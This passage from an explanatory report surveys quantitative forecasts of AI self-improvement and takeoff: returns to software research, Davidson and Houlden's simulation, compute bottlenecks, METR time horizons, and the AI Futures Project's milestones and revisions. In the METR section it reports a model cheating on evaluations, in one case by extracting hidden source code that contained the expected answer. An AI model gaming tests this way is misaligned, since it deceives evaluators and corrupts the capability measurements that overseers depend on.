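Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Since β equals λ/r, this factor is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), or 2^(1/r − 1) if λ is 1. The table also shows the result for λ = 0.3, close to what Davidson and Houlden assume after allowing for duplicated work and the need for experiments. The last two columns give the time for ten doublings (about three orders of magnitude) if the first doubling takes a month.

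| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, λ = 1 | Same, λ = 0.3 | Ten doublings, λ = 1 | Ten doublings, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 | 54 months | 15 months |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 2.7 months | 5.8 months |

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. When λ is 0.3, values of r just above and just below 1 give similar results for the first few orders of magnitude of improvement. Progress could be fast at first even if it is slowing down. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare with a recent year of AI progress from software and hardware together.

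The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is a physical limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. At that limit r is zero, so further research does not help.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists, because humans have been improving software for decades. The estimate requires measures of research effort and software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five areas of software, and in 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report the 2025 estimates.

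| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | None given; standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
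| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields of AI | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the intervals extend below 1. The data are also thinner than the intervals suggest. For every area except chess, Erdil and colleagues had one data point, an average rate of improvement over several years. For SAT solvers, they inferred that rate from another paper, which had concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. They therefore assumed that algorithms doubled in efficiency every two years, as chips historically did.

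The estimate of r measures research effort by the number of people who wrote papers on each subject. This count omits people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread, and it gives mediocre and outstanding authors equal weight. The true r is higher than the estimate if effort grew more slowly in the omitted fields than in the counted ones, and lower if it grew faster.

The chess estimate uses much better data, with 255 measurements of the Stockfish program between 2013 and 2024, and is the only one of the five below 1. However, it measures research effort by the number of test runs completed each day, which is closer to experimental computing than to human labour. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, gives an r of 2.4 for the chess data, almost three times the result of the full analysis. Eth and Davidson use the same shortcut to estimate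 an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, and they advise readers to treat that estimate with particular caution.

A takeoff model also needs λ, which is even harder to estimate. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from the data, but not the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in data on the whole US economy, where 67 years of figures gave only about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent observations would. The data also did not show with statistical confidence that adding researchers raised productivity.

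Chan and colleagues nevertheless use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, to estimate how fast an explosion could go. Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which implies that researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration takes about six years. The calculation also leaves out the immediate jump in labour when AI takes over the research, so it could underestimate the speed of the explosion.

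These estimates mostly measure training efficiency, while the equation requires the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can support. More efficient training can produce a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. The usual calculation understates r if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of ordinary ones can, and overstates r if part of the measured progress came from growth in hardware.

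*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids some of these difficulties by testing whether AI's current contribution is large enough for progress to accelerate without more labour or chips. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For progress to accelerate, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate, based on speed-ups that AI engineers report, puts the gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared. By that estimate the feedback loop is too weak for now, though the paper finds that it has been getting stronger. This is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what happens after AI has replaced people throughout the research process.

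### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company starts using ASARA. The inputs are the size of the initial jump in speed, the distance to the limits of software, and r. The simulation draws each input at random from a range, calculates the resulting path of progress, and repeats this many times.

| Input | Range | Median | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
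| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32 times | 8 | Small surveys, a simple economic model and judgement |
| r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | The computer vision estimate, with five adjustments |
| λ, reduced to allow for fixed experimental computing | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 | Assumptions about duplicated work and the value of experiments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6–16 orders of magnitude | 11 | Comparison with human learning, then mostly guesswork |

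For the initial speed-up, five AI researchers estimated how much ASARA would accelerate AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they converted this mean into a tenfold speed-up of software alone. When asked about each source of improvement separately, the same researchers gave much higher figures, equivalent to 28 times for software. A simple economic model gave 15 times, in which having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden lowered the median to 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

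They reached their value for r by adjusting the computer vision estimate step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as better use of tools | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware for which easy improvements remain | 1.7 |
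| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value of r is estimated from data, and the range runs from a third of the final figure to three times that figure. The cut from 4 to 3 looks small, because Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives labour and experimental computing equal weight. If both used to grow equally fast, half of past progress came from the growth in computing, so fixing the supply of chips should halve r to 2. Carrying that value through the remaining steps gives about 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies could not run more of these experiments as computing grew, because the training runs grew too.

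In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. With the median inputs, r drops below 1 after software has improved by roughly two of the eleven orders of magnitude available. Progress therefore accelerates at first but begins to slow long before software stops improving.

The results are in years of total AI progress at recent rates, from both software and hardware. Software supplies half of this progress, so achieving three years of AI progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column gives the probabilities if the initial speed-up continued without accelerating, slowing or reaching a limit.

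| Progress | Time taken | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, runs that accelerate and runs that slow down nearly cancel out, so the headline probabilities are almost the same as those implied by the guess about the initial speed-up. Someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 could therefore still expect three years of progress in one if they accept that ASARA would make software research at least six times as fast. The feedback loop affects the four-month results much more.

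Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute, could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs that think 30 times as fast as people into 30 million much more capable ones that think 120 times as fast.

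### Whether experiments hold back research

With no new chips, a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit what automated researchers achieve. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson applies the kind of formula he had used for partial automation. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so progress could speed up greatly but not without limit.

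Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well labour can replace computing in AI research. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, as Forethought assumes, r must first be multiplied by labour's share of research. A share of one half would reduce Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95, before any allowance for more capable models.

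If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research no matter how many AIs a company runs. Software progress can then accelerate without limit only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Under that condition, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

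Whitfill and Wu then counted only the number of experiments of nearly a leading model's size that a company could afford. This measure is appropriate if researchers can learn what works in a leading model only from tests that large. Leading models grew so quickly that each test became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

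Data from the same companies thus support opposite conclusions and cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, so the close statistical fit of the pessimistic version is not good evidence for it.

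The optimistic result is also somewhat uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but when they calculate computing prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. Given the margin of error, that estimate is compatible with a σ of exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why chips might not be such a tight constraint. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more tests of a given size. Researchers can also extrapolate from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could check experiments for errors beforehand, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and put more effort into methods that need little computing power, such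 as better prompts.

The argument about experiments needing less compute works only if small experiments are informative. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can experiment on last year's model with half the compute, but it will also use the new software to build a better leading model. The number of experiments it can run at that new frontier stays the same. The case for a software intelligence explosion therefore relies mainly on extrapolating from small experiments and on methods that need few experiments.

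History gives some support to the optimistic side. If the number of frontier-sized experiments had been constant and progress had depended only on them, software progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Measurements of software efficiency show no clear slowdown, which suggests that smaller experiments or extra researchers also contributed. But the number of frontier-sized experiments may not have been constant, in which case this evidence would no longer support the optimistic side. Later models do not necessarily resolve the question. Tadepalli, for example, leaves limits on experimental computing out of the analysis.

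### Training each new generation

Better algorithms do not immediately produce a better AI if a company has to train a new model to use them. Training runs can take three months or more. With the median eightfold speed-up, Davidson and Houlden's measure of software would double about every 11 days. It would double about eight times during a three-month run, and the resulting model would lack all the improvements found after the run began.

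Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut its training run to a third of the length and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute. The runs could keep getting shorter as progress sped up. Companies could also improve an existing model with additional training or better tools. The need to train new models would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

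Davidson and Houlden tested this in a second version of the simulation. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. In a typical accelerating run, the pace now doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. The probability of compressing three years of progress into one stays at 57%.

The second version of the simulation is a narrower test than it may seem, because its extra penalty applies only when the pace changes. The authors treat the delay from the first training runs as already part of their guess about the initial speed-up. So if a three-month training time would limit ASARA to a threefold speed-up at first, the simulation would not show that limit. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how strongly such slow processes would hold back research.

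### Guesses inside a formal model

Most of the inputs behind the 57% probability are opinions rather than measurements. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this, describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". They trust the broader conclusion that, over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it is now and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

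They point out that this conclusion also holds in the version with retraining and in another where AI gradually speeds up research before ASARA arrives. The gradual version gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year, compared with 18% in the original, partly because it starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. The agreement between versions shows that the result does not depend much on these details of the model, but they all take their inputs from the same chain of judgements, so it isn't evidence that the inputs are right.

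The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for a human brain from birth to adulthood. Matching human learning would therefore reduce training compute by four orders of magnitude, or two to six given the uncertainty. They then list ways to improve on human learning. For example, more data might increase efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying all the factors gives 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude. They cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

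This guess directly affects the most dramatic forecasts. The model treats each order of magnitude as one year of progress, so if the limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away, software alone cannot provide ten years of progress at any speed. Two-fifths of the assumed range is below that point. The claim that progress won't be 30 times as fast also depends on the limit being no more than about 16 orders of magnitude away.

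Writing the guesses down as numbers makes them easier to challenge. Davidson and Houlden published an online version of the model in which anyone can change the inputs, so a critic who thinks that experiments matter more can lower r and see how the results change. A verbal argument that AI would improve itself "very quickly" relies on similar assumptions about the first jump, the returns to research and the remaining room for improvement, but without specific values that a critic could dispute.

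## The AI Futures Project's milestones from automated coder to superintelligence

Forethought's model has one threshold, AI that can do all of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of thresholds from automated coding to superintelligence. The group can therefore give one date for AI that replaces a company's programmers and later dates for AI that replaces its researchers or everyone who works at a computer.

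The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in a podcast interview that they wrote it because many people said AI might take over, but few had worked out what that would look like (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates all its coding by early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

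### Five milestones

The first milestone in *AI 2027* was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company's programmers would be if they were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and were 30 times as numerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced it with a lower threshold, the Automated Coder (AC), which only has to match the company's existing programmers. The model also dropped the requirement for 30-fold speed and numbers from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Dates for the old and new milestones are therefore not quite comparable.

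| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all of a leading company's coding as productively as its programmers would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Meet the AC standard and choose research as well as if every researcher were as good as the company's best, using another 1% of its computing power |
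| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do those jobs at a level that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

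The SIAR definition requires a way to measure gaps between people. The AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited supply of researchers drawn from the same population as the company's staff, asks what fraction of them the AI outperforms, and converts that fraction into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be six standard deviations above that researcher, or nine above the median.

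Only about one researcher in 10¹⁹ would be as good as a SIAR, so nobody could confirm the milestone by comparing the AI with real people. The threshold also rises with the size of the company, because the best of 10,000 researchers is further from the median than the best of 100. The definition is still more precise than "far above the cleverest person". Lifland estimates that the best researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median one. If every standard deviation multiplies this value by the same factor, a SIAR would get 64 times as much as the median researcher.

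For ASI, the "median professional" is the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, if they had all trained for the job. This keeps the threshold from depending on how selective a profession is. TED-AI must be able to fill any tenth of the jobs with half of the country's AI computing power. It does not need to fill them all at once, since there might not be enough chips.

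SAR and SIAR concern AI research, while TED-AI and ASI concern almost all cognitive work. The model does not separately represent how AI learns fields such as medicine or law. It converts research ability into general ability using a rule that the AI Futures Project calls very rough.

### Three stages and research taste

The model calculates how quickly AI software improves, using the company's computing power, its staff and the help it gets from AI. The same equations apply throughout, but different inputs matter most in each of three stages.

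Stage 1 ends with the automated coder (AC). During this stage, AI takes over more and more of the coding, which lets researchers set up experiments faster. They still have to wait for chips to run the experiments on, so each further gain in coding speed accelerates research less than the one before.

In stage 2, from AC to SAR, further gains come mainly from research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. A company that can run only 100 large experiments a month gains much more from picking better experiments than from adding a thousand programmers. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it can first do all the coding.

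Stage 3 begins when human researchers are no longer needed. It can produce superintelligence within months, or progress can stall until the company gets more chips. To judge which is more likely, the AI Futures Project considers what would happen if only research taste were improving. Let b be the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and better taste alone accelerates progress.

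The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* implied a b of 0.64 to 0.78. With Lifland's median inputs, the 2025 model gives

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The formula has the same form as Forethought's, and 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Much of the change comes from a new estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, for which the group looked at how quickly AI had crossed the human range on other measures. The uncertainty is large, and b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations.

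Takeoff can still be fast when b is above 1, because the company in this model, unlike in Forethought's, can keep adding chips. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In August 2026 the group began to simulate the training runs that a company needs to turn better algorithms into a better AI, which somewhat slowed takeoff in the model.

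### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project estimated when the first milestone will be reached by extrapolating the time horizon, a measure of coding ability that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's tasks come from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of 66 shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

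METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and checks suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

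probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 at first had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would complete about 13% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

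The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an AI usually finishes much faster than a person. An AI with a given horizon cannot necessarily do everything an employee does in that time. METR's professionals are new to each task, like freelancers in their first hours on a project, and somebody who knows the code would often be quicker. AI also does worse on messier work and on work that people judge as a whole instead of with an automatic test.

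METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of this speedup came from the change in tasks. The old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, and the new set lowered the estimates for some older models while raising those for newer ones, such as GPT-5, which went from 138 to 214 minutes.

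| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Above 16 hours | No reliable estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | None reported |

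The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written after she joined METR. In January 2026 she had forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was close to the fast end of her range.

By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these, using estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR stopped giving precise figures above that level. METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected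 answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement. That weakness matters for the later milestones because research taste is largely judgement about which open-ended work to do.

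### Which horizon would replace a programmer

The original version of the AI Futures Model uses the time horizon to set the effective compute required for AC. The forecaster chooses the horizon an AC would need, usually at 80% reliability, and extrapolates the relation between horizon and effective compute to that horizon. The rest of the model calculates when a company reaches the required effective compute.

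Nobody knows what horizon AC requires. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would need one of 100 years. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A horizon of several years therefore has no clear meaning in terms of actual jobs.

The same AI can also have very different horizons on different kinds of programming. For tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher than on METR's tasks. For typical internal tasks at AI companies, it puts the horizon two or three times lower than on METR's. If those ratios applied to a model with a METR horizon of 40 hours, its horizon would be about five working months on the first kind of task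 and less than three working days on the second, which AC also has to do.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if the horizon doubles every four months. His median date for AC moved by more than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

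The effect of the choice depends on the shape of the trend. The table starts from an 80% horizon of one hour and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings get 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
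| 1 month | 7.4 | 4.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 6.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 7.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 years | 17.6 | 10.3 years | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |

On a superexponential trend like the one in the last column, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years, so even an extremely high requirement delays AC by only a few months. On a steady trend, raising the required horizon from one month to 100 years delays AC by three to six years.

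### Whether the trend is superexponential

The AI Futures Project argues for a superexponential trend on the premise that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate is always finite, so its growth has to speed up at some point. If one accepts the premise, this is a convincing argument that growth will eventually speed up, but it does not show when, and the change could come long after AC.

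METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date, and the exponential fitted the data up to early 2025 much better. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reply in tdo's thread noted that the superexponential curve published with *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the published curve contained an error. Horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve but 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario. The reply was therefore right about the published curve, but its evidence did not refute the model.

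The trend became steeper in 2024. Kokotajlo thought this was probably not the start of a superexponential rise, since progress on other benchmarks had sped up too. AI companies had begun to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, and he expected growth to slow once that use could no longer rise so quickly. By November 2026 the slowdown had not come. But a doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the 89 days METR had measured for the period since 2024, so these figures fit a fast but steady exponential better than a superexponential.

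The disagreement has a large effect on dates. With Kokotajlo's other December 2025 inputs unchanged, assuming steady exponential growth in the time horizon moved AC from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, could move AC anywhere from 2028 to 2049. He argued that the time horizon is too loosely defined to determine that parameter.

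### METR's simpler model

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. It adds automation to the equation that Forethought uses:

growth rate of A = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. This β is unrelated to the β in METR's curve.

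The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × A. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that raising it from 50% to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the model does not represent research taste separately. Both choices make the model more conservative than the AI Futures Model.

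In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At middle values of the other inputs, that pace would bring the share of tasks AI can do to 99% in late 2031, even if automation never sped up research. Kwa's date is a little later, probably because growth in computing power and staff slows after 2029 in the model.

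Kwa's model is useful evidence that AI could automate nearly all AI research in the early 2030s without superhuman taste or a superexponential trend. But 99% automation falls short of SAR, because the last 1% still needs people and limits how far AI can multiply their labour. The model's inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it. He doubted that anyone could test it on earlier data, because AI did little research before 2025.

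### Replacing the time horizon with coding uplift

The AI Futures Project came to share some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed two "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon: nobody knows which value corresponds to AC, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. They now gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at a leading company.

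An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the automated coder (AC) milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

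Estimates of the starting uplift from AI varied widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4.

| Input changed | Months until AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None (uplift 2 now, 20 at AC, doubling every 5 months) | 21 | May 2028 |
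| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The dates span less than three years, a much narrower range than the one Kwa found for the time-horizon method. The least secure input is the doubling time, which comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. Taken literally, these figures imply that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. But the first survey reported a median for only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second reported a geometric mean. The authors lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to other researchers.

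A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that multiplying the output of zero programmers by any factor still gives zero. AC requires AI to work without human programmers, which a survey of people who use AI does not directly test. A 20-fold uplift could mean that programmers still do the 5% of the work that AI cannot do, so the company would still need them. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually becomes able to do every coding task. That assumption is plausible, but the uplift figures do not show it.

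The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company as a third method. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates for AC, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

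### Grading *AI 2027*

Another way to forecast is to stretch the scenario's dates if events are following it more slowly than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this in February 2026 and found that the quantities they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
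| OpenAI's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October 2025 |
| AI speeds up software research considerably by the end of 2025 | Well behind the prediction |

By August they estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and its date for full coding automation become 28, so AC would arrive in mid-2027. They also counted some failed predictions, such as China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

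The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to the February average because it combined the uplift figure, which was only 17% of the prediction, with measures less closely tied to AI's practical abilities, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue also reflects real usefulness and had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project explained separately that the low uplift grade came largely from a mistaken baseline. The scenario's authors had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before a METR study found that it slowed some programmers down.

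That is a better defense of the later growth rate than of the forecast. A takeoff forecast depends on how much AI helps with research, and an average over unrelated quantities can look good while the most important one is far off. Extrapolating from the average also requires assuming that every part of the scenario will keep taking longer than predicted by the same factor, but the last year depends on a feedback loop that had barely started when the authors graded the scenario.

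### How the forecasts moved

The authors' dates first got later and then much earlier. The table gives medians and keeps the milestones apart.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| Around the end of 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
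| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

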